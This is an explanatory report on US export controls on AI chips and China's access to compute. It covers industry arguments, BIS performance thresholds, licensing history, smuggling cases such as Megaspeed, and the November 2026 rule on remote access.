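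American companies are also racing one another, so a lead over China does not let OpenAI slow down without losing ground to Google. Amodei answers that American companies, unlike rival governments, all have to obey the same law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to pace, and doubts that the industry should police itself. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the limits, but not a reason to have none, and Amodei is asking for legislation.

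### Who writes the rules

Anthropic's policy paper argues that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use everywhere. A leading country can decide who gets access and on what terms, and its companies choose how their models respond to requests to censor or spy on people. Other countries then have a reason to side with it, which enlarges the market for its products and the coalition behind its standards. Anthropic also thinks China would listen more carefully on safety if it were well behind.

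The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the best model will win the most users. A ministry in a poor country may prefer a cheaper model it can run on its own computers. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Anthropic concedes this weakness in one of its scenarios for 2028, in which Chinese companies win much of the developing world with second-tier models and older chips.

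A lead over China does not help the United States set rules for AI if its government does not want any. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Democracies also do not act together. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two Anthropic models. Allies that depend on American AI have little say in its rules if Washington can exclude them without notice.

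### Selling to China instead

Huang wanted to sell China more chips, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, has argued similarly. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. More programmers then write software for Huawei's products and fix their faults. If the developers buy from Nvidia, they build their work around its software, and switching becomes expensive. Nvidia also earns money for research, and the US government can still threaten to cut off sales. Nvidia gains from this policy, just as Anthropic gains from the opposite one.

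The Trump administration applies similar thinking to other countries through its programme to export American AI. The programme promotes complete packages of American chips, models and applications, so that foreign governments and businesses do not build on Chinese ones. Anthropic also supports this. The two camps agree, at least in principle, about selling to friendly countries, but disagree about China.

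They disagree partly about timing. When ChinaTalk's interviewer put Nvidia's argument to him, Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and thought policy should target those years. Anthropic likewise told the administration in 2025 that powerful AI might emerge by 2027. A stronger Huawei in 2038 hardly matters if AI can fully improve itself that soon and the benefits arrive within months, but it may matter more than a few months' advantage now if the benefits build up over decades.

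They also disagree about whether dependence gives leverage. It can, as China's 2025 deal with Washington over rare-earth magnets and chip-design software showed. But a threat to cut off supplies gets weaker with use, because the threatened country looks for other suppliers. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that Western countries will rebuild whole supply chains for rare earths and other critical minerals. China has had the same reason to replace American chips since 2022.

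Beijing does not seem eager to become dependent again. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. Anthropic points out that China launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the controls. Advocates of selling can reply that the controls showed China was right to start them, and that weak demand for a second-tier chip is poor evidence about demand for the best one. The low H200 orders suggest that permission to sell is not enough to create dependence, though they do not show which side is right about the cause of Beijing's reluctance.

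Renting chips gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer at once. For this reason, Amodei said he was less worried about Chinese companies that rented chips, although he thought large-scale renting eventually had to stop. A customer that is cut off still keeps any model it has already trained.

Rhodium compared two policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the government restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the projected ratio of American compute to compute available to Chinese firms in 2030. The leads in months use the same formula and growth rates as before.

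| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 (7 months) | 3 to 1 (5 months) |
| Strict | 17 to 1 (13 months) | 5 to 1 (7 months) |

If Chinese chip production does not depend on American policy, strict controls give the larger lead in either column. Huang argues that it does. If he is entirely right, strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a transactional policy keeps it slow. The ratio in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy, and with strict controls the United States would have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead that year. It would still have had a larger lead in the meantime. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027, which is among the years Amodei considers critical.

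Rhodium thinks both policies require the government to prevent evasion, because a threat to cut off rented compute is empty if the customer can get smuggled chips. It thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two, in which Washington fears Chinese retaliation too much to be strict and Beijing keeps building its own industry.

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes one proposed compromise, a sliding scale based on chip performance that would let American companies keep selling in China while restricting the most advanced chips. Officials would have to update the scale regularly, since a threshold that covers only the most advanced chips one year may restrict ordinary products a few years later.

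### What the pursuit of a lead may provoke

Some critics think the United States should not seek a lead over China. The Cairo Review's essay argues that each government will speed up because it fears the other, regardless of which is ahead. It quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei has since argued that the two countries will race by default, so a wide gap is safer than a narrow one. The underlying disagreement is about how much of China's effort is a reaction to American policy. Beijing wanted a strong AI industry before 2022, but the controls gave it a more urgent reason to build one without American suppliers.

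By May 2025 China had already retaliated against the controls with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths. Advocates of a lead rarely account for this retaliation, and a stricter policy would probably increase it.

The risk of sabotage is more speculative. The essay warns that as companies approach AI that could give one country a decisive advantage, the other may consider cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centres that train it. It also suggests that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made. The controls reduce what China would lose if war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, since it can no longer freely buy their best chips. China would still lose a great deal in such a war, and the essay's forecast has no precedent in AI.

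People who believe that a short lead in AI will become permanent should worry most about sabotage, because the country in second place would then have a strong motive to attack before it is permanently subordinated. That motive largely disappears if AI's effects are gradual, but so does much of the reason for seeking the lead.

### Agreement with Beijing

Critics also fear that trying to hold China back will make it impossible to agree on safety. The Cairo Review's essay argues that guardrails can be globally acceptable only if the Chinese government and Chinese companies help write them. As Amodei understood it in early 2025, China had shown little interest when Americans raised the subject. He thought that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two hostile governments to show restraint, though he would gladly accept an agreement that made things 10% safer.

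China's public position in 2026 was more welcoming. During his visit to Washington that September, President Xi Jinping said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting in November, he called on them to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi may well be sincere, but cooperation also appeals to the country behind in the race, particularly if it slows the leader or weakens the case for controls.

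At the September visit, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and Chinese State Council statements on these agreements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same words, except that the American one says "SI" for "super intelligence". The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country may build.

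The day after the White House announced the agreements, Trump ruled out going much further, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he rejected working with Xi on governing AI, because he thought it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He turned instead to a voluntary accord at home, which the leaders of six large American technology companies signed, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

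The American lead has made the president less willing to bargain with China. This is a problem for Anthropic's claim that a large lead offers the best prospects for engagement, although a lead may make China more willing to bargain.

The controls have not prevented narrow agreements. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and rented compute. Within days, Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent. That agreement did not require either country to give up any capability or let inspectors into its data centres. Under Amodei's plan, an agreement to slow development would require much more of China, which would have to stop trying to catch up while the United States continued to deny it chips.

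## Controls on the sale of chips

Any American lead that rests on compute depends on which chips companies may sell to China. BIS requires a licence for chips above a certain level of performance, rather than banning AI chips outright, because similar processors also run video games and weather forecasts. It has changed the limits several times since 2022, partly because chips have improved and partly because Nvidia kept designing new chips that fell just below the limits.

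### Measuring a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), or trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS does not count it. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that.

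Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a company could get around the TPP limit by selling a chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut the H200 into quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and the buyer could wire four of them together. But each would have a quarter of the area, about 204 square millimetres, so its density would still be 19.4. Data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 need a licence if their density is 5.92 or more. BIS also restricts less dense data-centre chips if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

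Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read every active weight. If the model with 400 billion active parameters from the earlier training example uses one byte per weight, the chips have to read 400 gigabytes per token. A server with eight H200s reads 38,400 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 96 tokens a second for a single user. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has only 15% of the H200's TPP, but eight of them could still produce up to 80 tokens a second. When many users share a server, it reads the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more.

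The table uses the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 | Licence since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No licence until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No licence until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Licence, case-by-case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Licence, case-by-case since January 2026 |
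| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence, presumption of denial |

### The first limits and the chips that fit under them

BIS announced the first general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on October 7, 2022. It required a licence for chips that reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds. Exchange speed matters in training because thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and constantly send one another their results.

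Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. Neither chip needed a licence, and the H800 kept the H100's full TPP. Engineers can hide much of the delay from slower links by having the chips exchange data while they calculate. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS said it had learned that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones.

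In October 2023 BIS dropped its test of link speed, the National Law Review reported, so slower links no longer exempted a fast chip. BIS added a test of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to order through them. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS would presume approval for sales there unless the buyer had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

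Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much lower arithmetic speed but kept very fast memory. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were just under both of the lower limits. The H20 was a poor chip for training. The 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example, which takes 31,000 H100s 90 days, would need about 207,000 H20s to finish in the same time. For serving users, though, the H20 was nearly as good as the best chips Nvidia sold anywhere at the time.

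BIS could have reduced this kind of adaptation by setting broader limits, but those would also have restricted more ordinary products. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule already found it too broad and too complicated. One told BIS that only a small group of experts could understand it, and that smaller firms would refuse lawful sales to be safe. Others wanted more time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

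### Memory, machines and foundries

Restricting chip sales achieves little in the long run if China can make equivalent chips itself. BIS has therefore also restricted what Chinese chip factories can buy and which chips foreign factories can make for Chinese designers.

The most important restriction is on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep them out of China, as Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee. A factory without them can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with an older machine. Each extra exposure slows production and may be slightly misaligned with the last, which reduces the share of finished chips that work. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used this method to produce advanced phone processors for Huawei in 2023.

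The October 2022 rule covered other chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese factories. The licence requirement affected factories that already had their machines, since the engineers who maintained them often worked for American suppliers. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) expanded the equipment rules. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make essential machines, introduced their own controls that year. Without those controls, Chinese factories could have replaced some American equipment with Japanese or Dutch products.

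In December 2024 BIS brought more foreign-made equipment under US jurisdiction and exempted countries that had comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, with a limit low enough to cover every type then in production. Before that, a Chinese company could make a competitive AI chip by combining its own processor with Korean memory. By the time the rule came, Chinese companies had already bought millions of memory stacks.

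Foreign foundries, which make chips that other companies design, were another source of supply. A foundry may not know how powerful the finished product will be, because the customer may refuse to let it analyse the design and another company may later package several pieces of silicon into one processor. Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020, but in 2024 TSMC found that silicon it had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo matched a component of a Huawei AI processor. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo.

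BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the TPP limit. Its January 2025 foundry rule therefore requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless BIS has approved its designer or the foundry can show otherwise, for example with a transistor count from a trusted packaging company. Foundries can check the process and the number of transistors much more easily than a customer's statement about performance. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster.

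The equipment rules have done more to limit China's supply of AI chips than to limit its total output of chips. SMIC's monthly capacity rose about 10% in the year to September 2026, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Most of this capacity is for less advanced chips. An industry expert quoted in the article named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, although the newspaper usually emphasises Chinese progress. Chhabra estimated in December 2025 that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that their production was probably about a hundred times as large.

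### A quota for most of the world

Until 2025, the rules mostly limited which chips a country could buy, not how many. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and capped the total TPP that most countries could import. BIS was worried about chips going to China through third countries and about Chinese companies using data centres abroad.

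The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy nearly without limit. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Most other countries, from India to Switzerland, would each have had a basic quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the quota. Companies that met security standards could apply to build larger data centres outside it.

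By the earlier calculation, 50,000 H100s are enough for a single 10²⁶-operation training run in less than two months, but they would not have supported a developer able to compete with the largest American ones. The quota would therefore have kept most countries, including some American partners that had done nothing to help China, dependent on American and allied companies for frontier AI.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not publish a comprehensive one, and for eighteen months companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule but kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with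 American technology.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 BIS used an "is informed" letter to require a licence for the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds. The letter covered chips that the TPP threshold had missed because they are slow at training, though good at serving users. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they paid the US government 15% of the proceeds. At the end of August Nvidia said the government had still not put this arrangement into a regulation (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had sold no H20s to China that quarter, but it thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next if political problems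 were resolved.

The H20 brought in only about $50 million of the $57 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Nvidia blamed the low sales on geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about the chip's security in July, and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it by the time Washington was willing to allow its sale.

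### Licences for the H200

On December 2, 2025, Chhabra urged senators to resist sales of chips like the H200. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow them. BIS put the policy into *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualifies. Nvidia's B200 is well above both limits.

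To get this review, the seller has to show that the export will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from products for American customers. The total TPP of the product sent to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. For example, if Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may ask to send up to 500,000 to China. The certification mentions factory capacity but not memory, which is scarcer. The ban on delaying American orders should cover memory too, but BIS would have to work out what caused a delay.

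Chinese buyers must screen customers who use the chips remotely and keep out military users. Buyers who rent out the chips also need BIS's approval before passing on model weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the licence application. BIS would probably struggle to check any of this inside a Chinese data centre. The limits on performance and quantity are much easier to enforce because they apply before the chips leave the United States.

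The rule applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. An independent laboratory tests a sample while they are in the United States. Importing the chips also lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which was one of the legal objections to the 15% payment on the H20.

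Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion it reported in data-centre revenue.

Far fewer chips reached mainland China than Washington was willing to allow. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two people who spoke to Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so licensed chips stored there have already cleared US export controls. Several large internet companies had each received about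 10,000 chips. Chinese officials had earlier told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models.

The figure of 600,000 chips is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in earlier quarters or may still own some, or the two sources may have overestimated the number. Nvidia's revenue is the more reliable figure, but it does not show how many chips entered mainland China.

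On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast. The announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned and one day after BIS announced its new rule on rented compute. Morrison Foerster does not list the H200 policy among the rules BIS changed in November, so companies can apparently still apply for licences, though as of early December Nvidia has no plans to use them.

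### What an older chip is still good for

When Trump approved the H200, it was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. By November 2026 it was two generations behind, because Nvidia had begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. The H200 is still as fast as it was, and a buyer who uses it instead of newer chips mostly just needs more money and electricity. This weakens any argument by supporters of sales that the H200 becomes less dangerous every year.

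The training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 31,000 H200s or about 13,600 B200s for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, the H200s would need about 43 megawatts and the B200s about 27. The extra electricity would be a problem in parts of the United States where the grid is short of capacity. It matters less in China, which added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to Chhabra.

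At the same speed, a company with 10,000 H200s would need about nine months for the run. The reported stock in Hong Kong could complete 19 such runs at once, or two runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's. It would also increase the compute in China by about a third, based on the earlier estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents. When serving a single user, where memory bandwidth is the limit, the H200 runs at 60% of the B200's speed.

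Prices in China also suggest that the H200 is still valuable. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If those servers contain eight B200s, buyers were paying over three times as much for 2.3 times the TPP, though part of the price difference may reflect the risk of buying a chip the US government has not approved.

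Both camps accept that the H200 is useful, but they disagree about whether selling it in China would take sales from Huawei or simply add to China's compute. In an interview quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang said that giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to a press release from the bureau.

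For now, H200s would probably add to China's compute. Huawei's output is small, lithography and memory limit how fast it can grow, and the tripling of H200 prices suggests that Chinese buyers cannot get enough compute from domestic suppliers. But Beijing's reluctance to let H200s in partly supports Huang, since it suggests that large imports would slow the move to Chinese chips. Beijing prefers to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for running models, which lets it get some benefit from American chips while guaranteeing domestic manufacturers a market. An analyst quoted by Tao expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

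Even a complete ban on the H200 would leave a large legal trade in weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card has a TPP below 4,800, the orders are equivalent to at most about 900,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. Linking so many small cards for one training run would be very inefficient, but they can run models for users quite well. Limits on individual chips therefore make large-scale training harder but do not limit a country's total compute.

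### Chip bills in Congress

BIS introduced and relaxed all these rules without a vote in Congress. Some members of both parties have tried to limit that discretion. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law. BIS's requirement that H200 exports not delay American orders has a similar purpose, though BIS can repeal it at any time.

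In December 2025, a group of senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would bar BIS for 30 months from relaxing its limits. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can with arms sales. That month the full House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that customers use over the internet.

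Pressure for legislation grew again in late November 2026. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, told ABC that he expected bipartisan support for a law on chip exports in the next Congress, which suggests he does not expect one from this Congress. According to Tao, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the same day that the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

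## Rented and smuggled chips

A licence to sell a chip limits where the chip goes and who owns it, but until November 2026 it did much less to limit who used the chip. A company can send its code and training data to a data centre in another country and bring back the finished weights, so Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad that Nvidia could not legally sell them. Some Chinese buyers got restricted chips from smugglers. Renting and smuggling need different remedies because only smuggling moves chips to a country where they are not allowed.

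### How renting worked

BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary of the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay where they are, and only data crosses the border. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia servers, install them near Kuala Lumpur and lease all of them to a developer in Beijing.

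A Chinese company could not own the chips without a licence, because the headquarters test for chip sales applied. In its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in a third country.

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described one rental. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives that held training data for a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. If each server held eight chips, the company had about 2,400. That is enough to train a good small model, but about a thirteenth of the number needed to finish the 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example in 90 days. The Malaysian operator had asked the company to sign the lease through a locally registered firm with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

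### How smuggling works

Diversion usually starts with a buyer in a country where the sale looks ordinary. The buyer orders servers for a data centre that may not exist, takes delivery, and passes them to a freight company under a false description. A server with eight H100s fits on a pallet and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a few flights can carry a valuable cluster.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Others in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

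A larger case shows why inspections that only count servers can fail. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that the conspirators had set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators uncover. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the central estimate is very uncertain. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at once. But smuggled chips go to many buyers,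 who may struggle to assemble a large cluster or get a broken server repaired.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for training AI models, was among Nvidia's biggest customers. American officials began investigating it in 2024 because they suspected it of passing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. This chronology comes from a statement the Commerce and Justice departments issued on November 17, 2026, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

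The government took no public action against Megaspeed for more than a year after the inspection. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce also reportedly held up an Entity List designation for months, even though Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted one. If these reports are right, a shortage of inspectors does not explain the delay.

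The case became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks exposed a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned the week before BIS announced its new rule (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, Associated Press). The Justice Department then took over the investigation as a criminal matter. On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, citing Reuters).

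Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but has not said that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing contains no finding that diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It could lawfully have rented chips to Chinese customers if the chips stayed outside China and Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, so investigators have to show where the chips went or who really owned the company.

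*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $30,000 per chip, that would pay for 400,000 H100s, though the true number is probably lower because such deals often include servers and networking equipment. The Entity List can stop Megaspeed from getting more chips, but it does not remove the ones it has. Delaying a company's listing therefore makes the listing less effective if the company keeps receiving chips in the meantime.

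### The November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access was the first policy response to the scandal, according to Dille (2026), *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," as quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS must still review the licence applications and enforce the rule.

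The rule took effect on November 19. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to customers covered by the headquarters test, mainly Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still allow large rentals.

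BIS controls the movement of a chip based on what the recipient will do with it, and has not declared that renting out a chip is an export. It can also control some chips that suppliers delivered before the rule, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. For example, a data centre in Thailand might buy 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and later lease them to a company in Shanghai. Morrison Foerster explains that the change of use can require a licence, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale.

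Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can still be found to have knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A supplier cannot rely on the *de minimis* exemption.

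Data centres that already provided more than the threshold must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This provision gives operators a strong reason to comply if they want newer chips, but less reason if they plan no further purchases.

The Remote Access Security Act, if it became law, would let BIS control access to a chip whether or not anyone moves it. This would matter most for data centres inside the United States. If Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, the chips never leave the country, so section 744.24 does not seem to apply when a Chinese customer rents them, but the Act could cover the rental.

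The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule exempts chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier files reports. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips for its Malaysian data centre without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not appear to extend to section 744.24, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Alibaba from that data centre.

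### What the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as an H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is 333 chips with B200s. Running 758 H100s takes about one megawatt, and renting them for a year would cost about $13 million at the rate assumed earlier. The table compares the threshold with the earlier examples and estimates.

| Use | H100s or equivalent | Multiple of the threshold |
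|---|---|---|
| Train a 32-billion-parameter model in 90 days | 370 | 0.5 |
| The licence threshold | 758 | 1 |
| The Malaysian rental, at eight chips per server | 2,400 | 3 |
| A 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days | 31,000 | 41 |
| A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 90 days | 300,000 | 400 |
| All of OpenAI's compute, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 2,300 |

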